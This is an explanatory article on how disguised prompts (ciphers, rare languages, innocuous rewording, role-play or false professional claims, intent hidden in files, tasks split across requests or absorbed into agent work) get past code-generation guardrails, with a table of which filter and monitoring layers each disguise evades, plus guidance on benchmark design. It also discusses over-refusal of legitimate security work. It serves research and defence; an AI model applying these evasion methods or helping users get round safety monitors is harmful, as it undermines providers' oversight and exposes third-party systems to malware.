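# Prompt obfuscation against the guardrails of code-generating language models

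## What a code-generation guardrail is and where a disguised request meets it

A large language model is a program that learns from enormous quantities of text and then produces text. Source code is text, so a model that drafts letters can also write working software. Some people ask for malicious software, such as programs that lock other people's files, steal their passwords or take a website offline. The companies that offer these models prohibit such requests, and a guardrail is everything that keeps a model from fulfilling them. It includes the refusals that developers train into the model, the filters they put around it, session monitoring and the provider's measures against accounts.

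People who want malicious code often disguise their requests because they know that a request stating its purpose openly will probably be refused. Prompt obfuscation means rewriting, reframing or splitting a prohibited request so that the model still interprets it correctly but the guardrail does not recognise it. Whether a disguise works depends a good deal on which part of the guardrail it meets, because the parts check different things.

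### One request, layer by layer

An administrator might ask a coding assistant for a script that lists which computers on an office network are running and which services each one offers. This is routine inventory work, but it is also one of the first things an intruder does inside an unfamiliar network, so the request is a useful example.

The request first reaches the input filter, a separate program or model that checks the prompt before the main model answers. The crudest input filter compares the prompt with a list of forbidden words. The large providers use classifiers, models that developers train to sort text into categories. Both kinds of filter have only the wording of the request and perhaps the conversation before it. They run before there is an answer to check, and they cannot find out who owns the network. The first check also has to use little compute, since it runs on every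 user's messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model that the company released in September 2026, describes a fast classifier that determines only whether a message concerns cybersecurity, or biology and chemistry. The inventory script does concern cybersecurity, so the classifier sends the exchange to a slower model without blocking it. The slower model works out where the response falls in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

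The next layer is the main model's trained refusal. The developer has trained the model on examples to decline some requests and help with others. Within a single conversation, the model has more information than any other layer. It can use the whole exchange, the attached files, the operator's standing instructions, and what it has learned about languages, slang and code. But it can't verify the administrator's claim that the office is their own, and it usually has no information from other conversations.

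Developers can also monitor a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes probes in its account of its second generation of classifiers. Probes are very small classifiers that use the activations to estimate whether an exchange is harmful. They add almost no computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. OpenAI uses something similar for higher-risk cases. When the activations look suspicious, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check has determined whether the content is harmful.

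The finished script goes through an output filter, which checks the answer, including generated code, before or while the user receives it. The filter can check the code itself, which loops over addresses, tries to connect to them, and tabulates the results, but the code still doesn't show which network the administrator will scan. A filter that checks only answers also misses any meanings the prompt has assigned to the words in them. Anthropic's earlier system checked inputs and outputs separately, and testers got past it with answers that looked innocent unless read alongside their prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer system that replaces the two filters with one "exchange classifier", which reads each output together with its input.

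Session monitoring looks beyond the single exchange or conversation considered so far. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account, to catch behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate. For example, a request for an inventory script is more concerning when followed by questions about getting into each machine on the list and leaving no trace, even if each request would pass alone. This monitoring often runs after the user already has the code. It also depends on linking related requests. OpenAI's threat model includes a user who combines individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools, and a monitor that groups traffic by account will miss this pattern once the user changes accounts.

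The last layer acts on the user. Anthropic may issue warnings or, in severe cases, close the account. As a milder measure, it can add instructions that steer the model's response when a classifier detects a possible attempt to get malware. OpenAI also considers the account's record. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk.

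Account measures can also loosen the guardrail. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised in October 2026, any user can review code for security, patch known issues or look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. The classifiers may interrupt other security work, such as malware analysis, but professionals who prove who they are and what they do can apply for access with less blocking. Identity therefore provides some of the context missing from the text of a request, though an account doesn't always show who is using it. Someone can steal a verified account, and one business account may serve thousands of people, which is why OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier for each end user.

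### The disguise, and what people confuse it with

Prompt obfuscation has to hide a request from the filter while keeping it understandable to the model. If someone scrambles a request so thoroughly that the model can't follow it either, the filter misses it but the model produces nothing harmful. Less extreme disguises can also impair the model: Anthropic found that those that worked against its older classifiers tended to make the model worse at its task, sometimes much worse.

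A word list can easily miss a request that the model understands. It is harder to see why trained refusal would miss one, because the same network does both the understanding and the refusing. Kumari writes in *Explained*, a newspaper article for general readers, that the model may understand the underlying request without recognising it as prohibited. Presumably this happens because developers teach refusal with a limited set of examples, while the model learns language from vastly more text, so it can understand wordings that it hasn't learned to refuse.

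"Jailbreak" is the more common and broader term. It covers any prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, including some that hide nothing, such as one filled with invented examples of an assistant complying.

Obfuscated code is different from a disguised request. Programmers obfuscate code to hide how a program works from the people and tools that analyse it. Software companies do it to protect their products, and malware authors do it to get past antivirus programs. A person can ask for obfuscated code in plain words, or disguise a request for readable code. Still, obfuscated code can affect whether a model refuses. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a small case study of one Claude model, found that the model refused to help with malware-like functions in readable code, but when the code was obfuscated, it treated the job as forensics and fully deobfuscated the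 malware. In that case the program was hidden and the request was open, which is the reverse of a disguised request.

In a disguised request the user is the adversary, whereas prompt injection comes from someone who plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or a comment in a code file. The model then acts against the wishes of the user, who may have asked for something innocent. OpenAI tests the two separately, though it also speaks of "direct" prompt injection when a user tries to override the developer's instructions, and some papers describe jailbreaks as a use of prompt injection. Because usage varies, anyone comparing two products' claims about "injection" should check which kind of attack each vendor measured.

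Measurements of guardrails suffer most when guardrail failures are confused with insecure code. If an honest user asks for a login page and the model writes one with a security hole, the request wasn't malicious and the model would have been wrong to refuse it. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, distinguish testing whether a model declines malicious requests from checking the code it writes for ordinary programming tasks for exploitable bugs. They found that a substantial share of the tests called "code security" do only the second. A model could do well on either and badly on the other, so a good score for secure code is no evidence about the guardrail.

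### Why code is a hard case

Harmful code is harder to recognise from the text alone than many other kinds of harmful content, because the same program can serve an attacker or a tester. In its account of the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic sorts security work into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, where "dual use" means useful for both harm and legitimate work. Writing ransomware is prohibited. Developing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw to get into a system, is high-risk dual use, because professional testers regularly do it under contract. Anthropic writes that the difference between a tester and an attacker lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, which the code doesn't show.

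The administrator's script is hard to classify in this scheme. General network administration is benign, while scanning publicly accessible systems is low-risk dual use, a category in which Anthropic blocks a large fraction of requests on purpose, as a safety margin. Yet the office script and the public scan could be the same file with a different range of addresses. Anthropic also concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques in the prohibited category, but it prohibits them anyway because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks.

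Someone can also request a harmful program without using an incriminating word, by describing what it does in terms of loops, file operations and network connections. Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) drew up a list of 83 malicious keywords for *RMCBench*, a set of requests for malicious code. Of the 182 requests they wrote without a jailbreak template, 80 contained a listed keyword and 102 did not. Models at the time refused the second group much less often, but the two groups did not ask for the same programs, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Word lists can also flag defensive requests, such as a security analyst's request for a script to find traces of ransomware in a log file.

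Researchers began to study code as a separate problem fairly recently. In 2023 they mostly studied jailbreaks in general, using prompts that covered many kinds of harm and only occasionally involved code. *RMCBench*, published in 2024, has 473 prompts. Some ask for code in words, and others give the model malicious code to complete or translate. Chen and colleagues called it the first benchmark for resistance to malicious code, which is debatable, since Young and Moody place AdvBench, a general set from 2023, and the CyberSecEval family in the same line of work. By May 2026, Young and Moody had found thirteen such sets, ranging from 100 to 12,662 prompts. The eleven models tested in *RMCBench* included ChatGPT-4 and Llama 2, and its results are weak evidence about any model now on sale.

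### Refusals, bypasses and false refusals

Three rates describe how a guardrail performs. The refusal rate is the share of malicious requests that the system declines. The bypass rate, also called the attack success rate, is the share of malicious requests that get an answer judged harmful by a stated standard. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the system declines. The counts below are invented.

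| Requests | Total | Declined | Harmful answer | Harmless answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, plain | 200 | 180 | 12 | 8 |
| Malicious, disguised | 200 | 110 | 50 | 40 |
| Legitimate | 1,000 | 30 | 0 | 970 |

For plain requests, the refusal rate is 90% (180 of 200) and the bypass rate is 6% (12 of 200). Disguising the requests lowers the refusal rate to 55% and raises the bypass rate to 25%. The false refusal rate is 3%.

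Forty of the disguised requests got a harmless answer, perhaps because the model misread the disguise or the program didn't run, so the refusal rate and the bypass rate do not add up to 100%. Counting every answer other than a refusal as a bypass would give a bypass rate of 45% instead of 25%. The definition of harm matters as much, since the rate will be higher if "harmful" means code that looks malicious than if it means code that works.

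The third row is included because a system that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate but is useless. For the same reason, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the launch article for an index of model safety, scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In security, false refusals often hurt defenders. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) warns that systems that block explanations of security topics along with working malicious programs risk undermining teaching, research and defensive practice.

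Each row of the table counts single requests rather than whole conversations. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops. A rate also applies only to the layers that were running during the test. The jailbreak results in OpenAI's system card come from the main model without the classifiers that surround it in production. They measure trained refusal, and treating them as the deployed product's bypass rate would probably make the product look weaker than it is.

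## The kinds of obfuscation and what each hides from a filter

A disguise can work because the main model understands more than the safeguard that checks the request, or because the developer's refusal training didn't cover the form the request takes. Suppose the administrator from the earlier example asks in Welsh for the inventory script. An English word list finds nothing, and a small classifier trained on little Welsh may not do much better, but the main model reads Welsh well enough to write the script. Whether it would refuse a prohibited request in Welsh depends on how well its refusal training, presumably mostly in English, carries over to Welsh.

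### Why a disguise works

This explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two ways in which refusal training fails. The first, "mismatched generalisation", is the gap already described between the vast text from which a model learns language and the limited examples that teach it to refuse. The second is "competing objectives". Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other until refusing looks like the worse answer.

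Wei and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful prompts adapted from the developers' own safety tests. When they put the prompts into a standard text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not interpret them. The more capable GPT-4 could, and it gave harmful answers to about a third, against 3% for the plain prompts. As mismatched generalisation predicts, a more capable model can therefore be more vulnerable to encoded prompts. To test competing objectives, they added instructions that ruled out the usual forms of refusal. GPT-4 then gave harmful answers to a quarter of the prompts, which is only eight, and to none when they reversed the instructions. They described their confirmation as indirect because they could not inspect the models or their training data.

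Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the account a "prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for such failures were not sufficiently understood. Better evidence has come from researchers who study the internal workings of open models, whose weights anyone can download.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, recorded the activations of three small models as they processed harmful and harmless requests. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a "direction". The further a new request's activations point along it, the more harmful the model represents the request as being. They found this harmfulness direction at the last token (a word or part of a word) of the request, and a separate refusal direction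 slightly later, at the end of the formatting that closes the user's turn. When a model had wrongly answered a harmful request, the request's activations still grouped with those of other harmful requests at the earlier position, but with those of accepted requests at the later one.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things by appending a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the model's answer from the normal "no" to "yes", while pushing along the refusal direction tended to leave it at "no". So a model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it, and they found that some jailbreaks work this way.

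*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of disguise on two small models. Persona framing, in which the model plays a character, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place, which is consistent with competing objectives. Code obfuscation suppressed both signals, so the prompts looked much like benign ones, which is consistent with mismatched generalisation. Rewording fits these explanations less well, because it suppressed the harmfulness signal but the model complied even though the refusal signal was active. This result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress refusal.

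They also measured the first 32 tokens of each answer, where the harmfulness signal returned strongly for persona framing and rewording, and more weakly for code obfuscation. By then, the model had already started to comply. Retraining the models so that the two signals rise together cut the average bypass rate more than fourfold. These results support the explanation fairly well, but they come from models far smaller than the commercial ones. The directions also come from AdvBench, where Young and Moody found that about a quarter of the prompts ask for code.

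Competing objectives are mainly a problem for the main model, which has to be helpful but also refuse harmful requests. A separate classifier doesn't have to be helpful, so it should fail mostly by not recognising the request. Wei and colleagues argued that safeguards therefore need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter can't flag a message it can't decode. Using the main model's own activations comes close to this with little extra compute. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector called Latent Guard, which matched or beat the dedicated safeguard model Llama Guard 3 8B across several types of jailbreak. But a detector that relies on the prompt's activations would presumably miss code obfuscation, where the prompt leaves so little signal, so the system also needs a check on the answer.

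The six kinds below differ in what they hide. One prompt can belong to more than one of them.

### Altered characters, ciphers and rare languages

Altering the text of a prompt hides its words from a filter. A word-list filter matches strings of characters, so it misses a listed word once the characters change. A classifier fails more gradually, depending on its training data. The code-generating model can often still interpret the altered text because its training data contained many languages and notations.

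The ciphers a model can decode also change between versions. GPT-4 gave unclear or off-topic answers to 62% of the prompts in one simple cipher, but Wei and colleagues suggested that its successor might be able to decode it. A provider that upgrades the main model but keeps the old filter may let through prompts that the new model can decode and the filter can't.

Altered text usually shows signs of alteration, such as strange letter frequencies or mixed alphabets, that a filter can detect without understanding the message. These signs justify a closer check but are a poor reason to block a request, since programmers routinely paste in certificates, image data and other encoded material. Text in a rare language such as Welsh lacks these signs, and a filter that treats Welsh as suspicious will mostly flag Welsh speakers who aren't disguising anything.

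The natural countermeasure is to decode or translate the text before classifying it. If the system can't recover the meaning, it can pass the request to a model about as capable as the main one. The output filter has an advantage with code because a program has to be in a language that a computer accepts, so the script may be readable even when the request was not. If the answer is encoded too, the output filter also has to decode it first.

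### Harmless wording in place of incriminating words

Without using the word "scan", the administrator could ask for a program that tries each address in a range and records which ones reply. The request hides the activity's usual name but describes it in full. The model has nothing to decode, because programmers normally specify software this way.

Word lists miss such a request completely. Classifiers and trained refusal do better if their training examples included descriptions of behaviour than if the examples mostly contained the obvious terms. The *RMCBench* comparison in the previous section did not show how much the wording mattered. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairer comparison, because its test set, MalwareBench, applies the same 11 published jailbreak methods to each of 320 malicious coding requests. Harmless wording drew the fewest refusals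 of the 11 methods and worked better than placing the request inside an invented scene.

The prompt still describes the program's behaviour, and the more of that behaviour it describes, the easier it seems to be to recognise. Li and colleagues found that models refused 67% of detailed malicious requests and 47% of rough ones. One explanation is that a detailed request specifies more of the functions that make a program harmful.

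A filter should therefore classify what the program would do, whatever the request calls it. The output filter is well suited to this because the code has to perform the function even if the prompt avoided naming it. For dual-use programs such as the inventory script, the output filter will still need other information.

### A legitimate-seeming setting or authority

Some prompts state the action openly but hide its purpose behind a false context. The context can be fictional, with the model playing a character or writing a scene, or it can be professional. Young and Moody describe a test set, ASTRA, whose prompts present malicious tasks as penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems), compliance audits or security research. They distinguish these professional contexts from fictional personas because a coding assistant might plausibly help in a professional setting.

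Disguising a request as role play acts mainly on the model's trained refusal, as Chua and colleagues found for persona framing. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that role play relies on a model's ability to adopt assigned roles, which developers deliberately train into some models. Removing that ability would spoil legitimate uses. Wei and colleagues saw an early example of this tradeoff in Claude v1.3, which refused every role-play attack they tried but also refused a harmless request framed the same way.

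Fictional frames are often recognisable because people reuse them. Chen and colleagues added templates from a public website to harmlessly worded requests, and the average refusal rate rose from 28% to 36%. Results varied a lot between models. ChatGPT-3.5, the target of many of these templates, refused far less often with them, while ChatGPT-4 refused more often. Presumably some developers had trained their models on templates already in circulation. A filter can also learn to recognise such templates, but only after they have become known.

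A false professional claim is harder to detect, because an honest tester and an impostor can write the same sentence. The filter can ignore the claim and classify only the requested action, which works for things that are prohibited in any setting, such as writing ransomware. For dual-use work, the provider has to check the claim outside the conversation by verifying who holds the account and perhaps which systems they have permission to test.

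### Intent left unstated or carried by code and files

A user can also leave the purpose out of a request. The administrator might attach a half-finished script and ask the model to write the missing function. If the script were malicious, the typed request would still look harmless, because only the file would reveal the intent.

An input filter that receives only the typed message can't detect a malicious request placed in a code file. A filter that also receives the file may still miss the request if its training examples were mostly prose. The main model can easily follow it because developers train the model to complete unfinished code. Chen and colleagues found that models refused 12% of requests to complete or translate malicious code, compared with 40% of requests that described the program in words. They suggested that models may be less sensitive to malicious purposes when the input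 is code.

Another test set, RedCode, gave the opposite result. According to Young and Moody, agents tested on it rejected risky instructions more often in code than in ordinary language. The tasks differ, since Chen and colleagues asked models to finish or translate programs and RedCode asks agents to carry out risky operations. I wouldn't assume from either result that code always makes a model less likely to refuse.

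The evidence is in the assembled program, so a filter should check the attached files together with the answer, because the missing function may contain only a loop. Chen and colleagues counted any completion of a malicious program as harmful, even if the added lines would be harmless alone, and a filter needs much the same rule. This rule will also flag legitimate requests, such as a malware analyst's request to translate a hostile script into a language they know better.

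Sometimes the input contains nothing harmful for a filter to find. Young and Moody describe a set of 1,559 ordinary-looking developer requests, built with a tool called Scam2Prompt, that led models to write code containing the addresses of scam websites. An innocent developer could have sent any of them, so it is debatable whether they are disguised requests at all. The harm is easier to detect in the output, where a filter can check each address against lists of known malicious sites. The researchers labelled the answers the same way.

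If the files don't reveal the purpose either and the finished program is dual-use, the provider can look for clues to the purpose only in what it knows about the account or its other requests.

### A task split over several requests

A person can divide a prohibited task into parts that each look routine, which hides the relation between the parts from a filter. They could easily split the administrator's script into three requests: one for a loop over addresses, one for a connection test, and one for a function that prints a table.

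When a user splits a task across several requests and puts the pieces together afterward, the filter receives too little of the task, and a more intelligent filter would not receive any more. The usual explanation, that the main model understands more than the filter, fits this kind of obfuscation badly because the model only has to understand the part in front of it. Even a filter exactly as capable as the main model would pass each request, and it would be right about each one taken alone.

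Splitting a task across several exchanges hides it from every layer that checks one exchange at a time, including an exchange classifier. Trained refusal is less vulnerable, but only when the pieces are in the same conversation. The section on conversations and agents covers how often splitting works, though there is little evidence, since only one of the thirteen test sets that Young and Moody reviewed, MOCHA, tests it.

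The parts have to fit together, so they often show signs of being related. They may share variable names or file formats, or one may produce exactly the data that the next one reads. The requests also tend to come from the same account within a limited time. A defender can classify the whole conversation at each turn, or keep a running summary of what the user has built so far and classify that. A defender can also link requests across sessions, though this reduces users' privacy somewhat.

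Long projects by honest developers have all these features too. Nearly everyone who builds software with a model asks for it in pieces, so requests that fit together are very weak evidence of misuse unless the filter also assesses what they would produce together.

### A task absorbed into an agent's ordinary work

A coding agent reads and writes files, runs programs and works over many steps. A user might ask it to get a project working when one component of the project is a harmful program. The instruction is an ordinary one in software development, and the harmful step is one of perhaps hundreds.

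This differs from attaching a file to a request because the agent finds much of the material itself after the input filter has finished. The filter checked only a harmless-looking instruction to get a project working. An output filter designed for chat may miss the agent's code, because it checks the text sent to the user and the agent writes code straight to disk. The model's training can still lead it to refuse at any step, but each step looks like a small continuation of work in progress. The agent can follow the instruction because it has the project's files and developers have trained it to finish tasks.

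Two sets in Young and Moody's review test coding agents. One, JAWS-Bench, gives agents an empty workspace, a single partly written malicious file, or a malicious project of several files with one function missing. The JAWS-Bench paper reports that bypass rates rise when a model works inside an agent.

On the other hand, an agent leaves more evidence than a chat, because the provider can log each file it opens, each command it runs and each connection it attempts. To counter obfuscation, the provider can check actions as well as messages, especially before the agent runs a program or contacts another machine, and classify the project as it stands at that moment. Checking every step would be slow and expensive, so the provider has to decide which steps are worth checking.

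Some controls don't depend on recognising intent. Young and Moody include a set of prompts called CIRCLE, which asks hosted code interpreters (services that run the code a model writes) to execute programs that exhaust processor time, memory or disk space. Half of the prompts are openly malicious and half sound plausibly benign, and models refused the benign-sounding ones less often. A fixed limit on memory and running time would stop either version. Blocking an agent's network access would also prevent it from scanning a network, however the request was worded. These limits protect the provider and other people's systems only while the program runs inside the agent's environment, not if the user takes the code and runs it elsewhere.

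### Other groupings, and the kinds set against the layers

Li and colleagues sort their 11 methods into three classes. Template completion covers three methods that place the request inside a prepared text, prompt rewriting covers six that change the request itself, and LLM-based generation covers two in which another model writes the disguise. Because these classes describe how an attacker produces a prompt, they are useful for building a test set but less useful for building a filter. Prompt rewriting includes both ciphers and harmless wording, and a decoder helps only with the ciphers. A prompt written by another model could use any kind of obfuscation, and a filter can't detect who wrote it. The classes also leave out splitting and agents, since MalwareBench consists of single prompts.

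Li and colleagues found that models have different weak points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worst against one of the template methods, while Qwen-Coder-Turbo resisted most of the template methods but did worse against a word-substitution cipher. An average over all methods would hide this difference from anyone choosing a filter for a particular model.

Young and Moody describe test sets along three axes. Modality is the type of input or environment, such as a written description, existing code or an agent. Turn structure is whether the test uses one message, a conversation or an agent's series of steps. Elicitation style is whether the prompt states its intent directly, adds a jailbreak, or is indirect. The first two axes show which guardrail layers a test can exercise. For example, a set of single messages can't test session monitoring. The third axis is too coarse for a filter designer because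 it classes both unstated intent and split tasks as indirect. A filter may catch unstated intent in one answer, but it needs several requests to catch a split task. Young and Moody also list *RMCBench* as direct, even though many of its prompts avoid incriminating keywords and another 100 use jailbreak templates.

The table shows which layers each kind of disguise is likely to get past and which layers still have some signal they could use to detect it. The entries follow from the mechanisms above, and nobody has measured all of these combinations on one system.

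| Kind | Input filter | Trained refusal | Output filter | Session monitoring | Account measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered characters, ciphers, rare languages | Misses the words unless it decodes or translates them | May not cover the form | Can check the code if it comes back readable | Can notice repeated use of odd encodings | Add little |
| Harmless wording | Word lists fail; a classifier can recognise the behaviour | Weaker without the usual terms | Can check what the code does | Can add context from related requests | Help with dual-use work |
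| Legitimate-seeming setting or authority | Can recognise known templates, but can't verify a claim | The main weak point | Can judge the action without the frame | Can find claims that contradict each other | Can verify identity and permission |
| Intent unstated or in files | Misses it if it reads only the typed message | Often weaker when the intent is in code | Needs the files as well as the answer | Can reveal a purpose that one request leaves out | Help when the text settles nothing |
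| Task split over requests | Passes each part | Has the earlier turns only within a conversation | Passes each part | The main defence | Help link sessions, until the user changes accounts |
| Task absorbed into an agent's work | Checks only the opening instruction | Meets small steps in work already under way | Misses files and commands unless it covers actions | Can use the full log of actions | Can restrict which tools an account may use |

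## Deciding what counts as malicious and building a test set

To measure how often these disguises work, a tester needs a set of requests that the guardrail should refuse. The choice of requests affects every rate the test produces. If the developer permits a quarter of the requests labeled malicious, a guardrail that works exactly as intended could have a bypass rate of 25%.

### The developers' rules on malicious code

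The obvious starting point is the published rules of the company whose model is under test. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a section on breaking into computers and networks, announced in the company's 2025 *Usage Policy Update*. The section lists prohibited acts, including creating or distributing malware, developing tools for denial-of-service attacks (which overload a service until it stops responding), and looking for vulnerabilities in a system without its owner's authorisation. It makes an exception for lawful security research, testing and tool development on systems that the user owns or has permission to test.

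OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force from 20 November 2026, cover the subject in one clause, which prohibits the destruction, compromise or breach of "another's system or property", including "malicious or abusive cyber activity". According to the *GPT-5-Codex system card*, OpenAI wrote a more detailed policy on malware development to train an earlier coding model, but the usage policies don't include that detail.

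Neither company's usage rules define malware, so they leave the tester a lot to decide. The requests below are all harmless or borderline.

| Request | Anthropic's rules | OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|
| A script that lists the computers and services on a network | Permit it with the owner's authorisation. Without it, they prohibit looking for vulnerabilities, and a list of services may fall short of that | It breaches nothing, but might be "abusive cyber activity" |
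| A program that sends a website heavy traffic to see how much it can take | Prohibit tools for denial-of-service attacks, but permit testing one's own site | Depends on whose site it is |
| A program that records which websites a teenager visits on a parent's laptop | The parent's ownership may satisfy the rule on monitoring devices, but another rule requires the consent of the person tracked | The laptop isn't "another's system", but a privacy rule prohibits monitoring people's private information without their authorisation |
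| A drill program that renames files in a test folder so that an IT team can check its ransomware alarms | Permit testing one's own systems, but don't say whether an imitation counts as malicious code | It affects nobody else's system |
| An explanation of how ransomware spreads, for a staff course | The section on computer systems prohibits creating and distributing ransomware and doesn't mention explaining it | Don't mention it |

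Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibits installing malware or monitoring software "without authorization", so it presumably also permits a researcher to install malware on their own isolated computer.

A developer's filters can also be stricter than its rules. The exception in Anthropic's policy covers the whole section, including the ban on malware. But Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* says that the filters block ransomware development by default, and that users can't get this block lifted through the self-service application. Under the policy, a block doesn't necessarily mean the user has broken a rule. If a company's security team asks for ransomware code to test its own systems and the filter blocks the request, that is arguably a false refusal under the policy, but a correct one by the filter's standard. A tester should therefore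 state which standard the test set follows.

The right response to a request can also depend on the account that sent it. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* treats code review and patching as common defensive work, and suggests more specialised access for exploit development and malware analysis. Anthropic now offers three tiers of verified access (Defense, Red Team and Specialized), and its usage policy applies in full at every tier. A refusal that is correct for an ordinary account may be a mistake for a verified one, so the tester needs to record which account sent each request.

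A tester can sort the candidate requests into three groups: those the rules prohibit in any setting, those they clearly permit, and those they permit only with authorisation. The tester then measures the bypass rate on the first group and the false refusal rate on the second. Results for the third can be reported separately, since no single answer to those requests is right for every user.

### Code requests and knowledge requests

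The last request in the table asks only for an explanation. Many test sets mix such knowledge requests with code requests, which ask for a working program, and report a single refusal rate. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* points out that two very different models can then get the same rate. One answers questions about cryptography but won't produce malware, and the other does the reverse. The model that produces malware is far more dangerous, because a person can run a program immediately but still has to work out how to apply an explanation.

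The refusal rate also depends on the mix of request types in the test set. Suppose a model refuses 95% of malicious knowledge requests and 50% of malicious code requests. It would refuse 72.5% of a set with equal numbers of each, but only 54.5% of a set with nine code requests for every knowledge request.

In May 2026, Young and Moody, who also wrote the review of thirteen test sets, built a prompt bank by sorting existing prompts into requests for code and requests for knowledge. They filtered prompts from RMCBench, CySecBench, AdvBench and the undisguised part of MalwareBench down to 3,133. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Zhipu AI and Alibaba then labelled each prompt as code or knowledge, and each prompt received the majority label. The label depends on the form of the expected answer, so a request to "develop a plan" is a knowledge request even though "develop" sounds like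 programming. After a final quality check, the bank contained 1,554 code requests, plus 388 knowledge requests for comparison.

Keywords were a poor way to find code requests. Young and Moody filtered CySecBench for phrases such as "write" or "create a script", which left 1,820 of its 12,662 prompts. The panel labelled 1,125 of those (62%) as knowledge requests.

They also tried a version with extra labels for mixed and unclear prompts, but dropped it because the models disagreed more often, mainly about which prompts were mixed. Using two labels makes the results more consistent, but some requests are mixed. Someone who asks for a tutorial with a working example wants both an explanation and a program, and a tester who needs clean categories should probably leave such requests out.

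All five models gave the same label for 69% of the prompts, and for about two-thirds of the rest, at least one model returned an error. This is good agreement, but no human labelled even a sample, so the models could share a mistake. The paper also contradicts itself slightly by reporting that every prompt got at least three matching votes, when some of the 98 prompts on which two models failed had only two votes for the winning label.

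A more serious limitation for a tester is that the panel never judged whether a request was malicious. The bank relies on the original sets for that, and they aren't always reliable. The paper's example of a typical CySecBench prompt is a request to list the OWASP Top 10, a public list of security risks in web applications. The filter was meant to remove such prompts, but anyone who borrows from the bank should still check each request against their own definition of malicious.

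It isn't yet clear how differently models treat the two kinds of request. In their review, Young and Moody cite their own unpublished test of thirteen coding models, which refused nearly all the knowledge requests but refused code requests less often, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. (They actually write that the models were "complying" with code requests at lower rates, but this must be a slip, because compliance with knowledge requests was already close to zero.) Other researchers can't check these figures until the study is published. The subject matter may explain part of the gap. All 388 knowledge requests in the bank come from AdvBench, which also covers fraud, weapons and disinformation, whereas most of the code requests come from sets about malware and cyberattacks. Young and Moody call the two groups "matched" but don't explain how they matched them.

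### Writing the plain requests

The tester can now write the plain requests, which state their purpose openly. Young and Moody recommend fixing the inclusion criteria before building the set, so that the tester can't change them after seeing the results. Recording why each request is prohibited also lets a reader dispute one label without rejecting the whole set. Of the thirteen sets in the review, only ASTRA includes these reasons, and it does so for all 1,995 of its prompts.

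The requests should cover many types of malicious program, because a model may have learned to refuse only the well-known ones. Young and Moody merged the categories of the thirteen sets into 22 and estimated how many prompts each contains. Ransomware, spyware and phishing each appear in at least seven sets. Only ASTRA explicitly covers malicious firmware (software built into a device), with about 50 prompts. Two sets cover supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a component that other software relies on, and ASTRA has about 60 of those prompts. These prompt counts are rough because Young and Moody assumed an even spread across categories for sets that publish no breakdown.

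Some of these gaps may be hard to fill. Young and Moody note that a firmware exploit usually requires a copy of the device's software and debugging equipment, so a single prompt isn't a realistic way to ask for one. Even so, a company that sells a coding assistant to device manufacturers would learn very little about firmware from these sets, and an overall bypass rate would not show this gap. The tester should publish the number of requests in each category alongside the overall rate.

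The total number of prompts can be misleading. JailbreakBench, the smallest of the thirteen sets, has 100 prompts, but only about ten concern malware and hacking. MalwareBench has 3,520 prompts, but they are disguised copies of 320 requests, eleven for each, and a tester learns much less from eleven copies of one request than from eleven different requests. None of the thirteen sets reports an agreement statistic for its refusal labels, which would measure how often independent judges agree beyond chance.

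### Pairing plain and disguised requests

The tester then writes at least one disguised version of each plain request, asking for the same program. This prevents the tester from mistaking a difference between tasks for an effect of the disguise. If the disguised requests ask for milder programs, a model will probably refuse them less often even if the disguise does nothing.

Pairs also contain more information than two separate rates. Suppose a model refuses 180 of 200 plain requests and 110 of their 200 disguised versions. The results might break down like this:

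| | Refuses the disguised version | Doesn't refuse the disguised version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the plain request | 104 | 76 |
| Doesn't refuse the plain request | 6 | 14 |

In 118 pairs the result was the same both times. In the other 82, the disguise got past a refusal 76 times and caused a refusal six times. If the disguise had no effect, these 82 pairs should split about evenly, 41 each way. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum. Here that is 70² divided by 82, or about 60, and chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty. The tester should also read the six requests that were refused only when disguised, because the model may have refused them just for looking strange.

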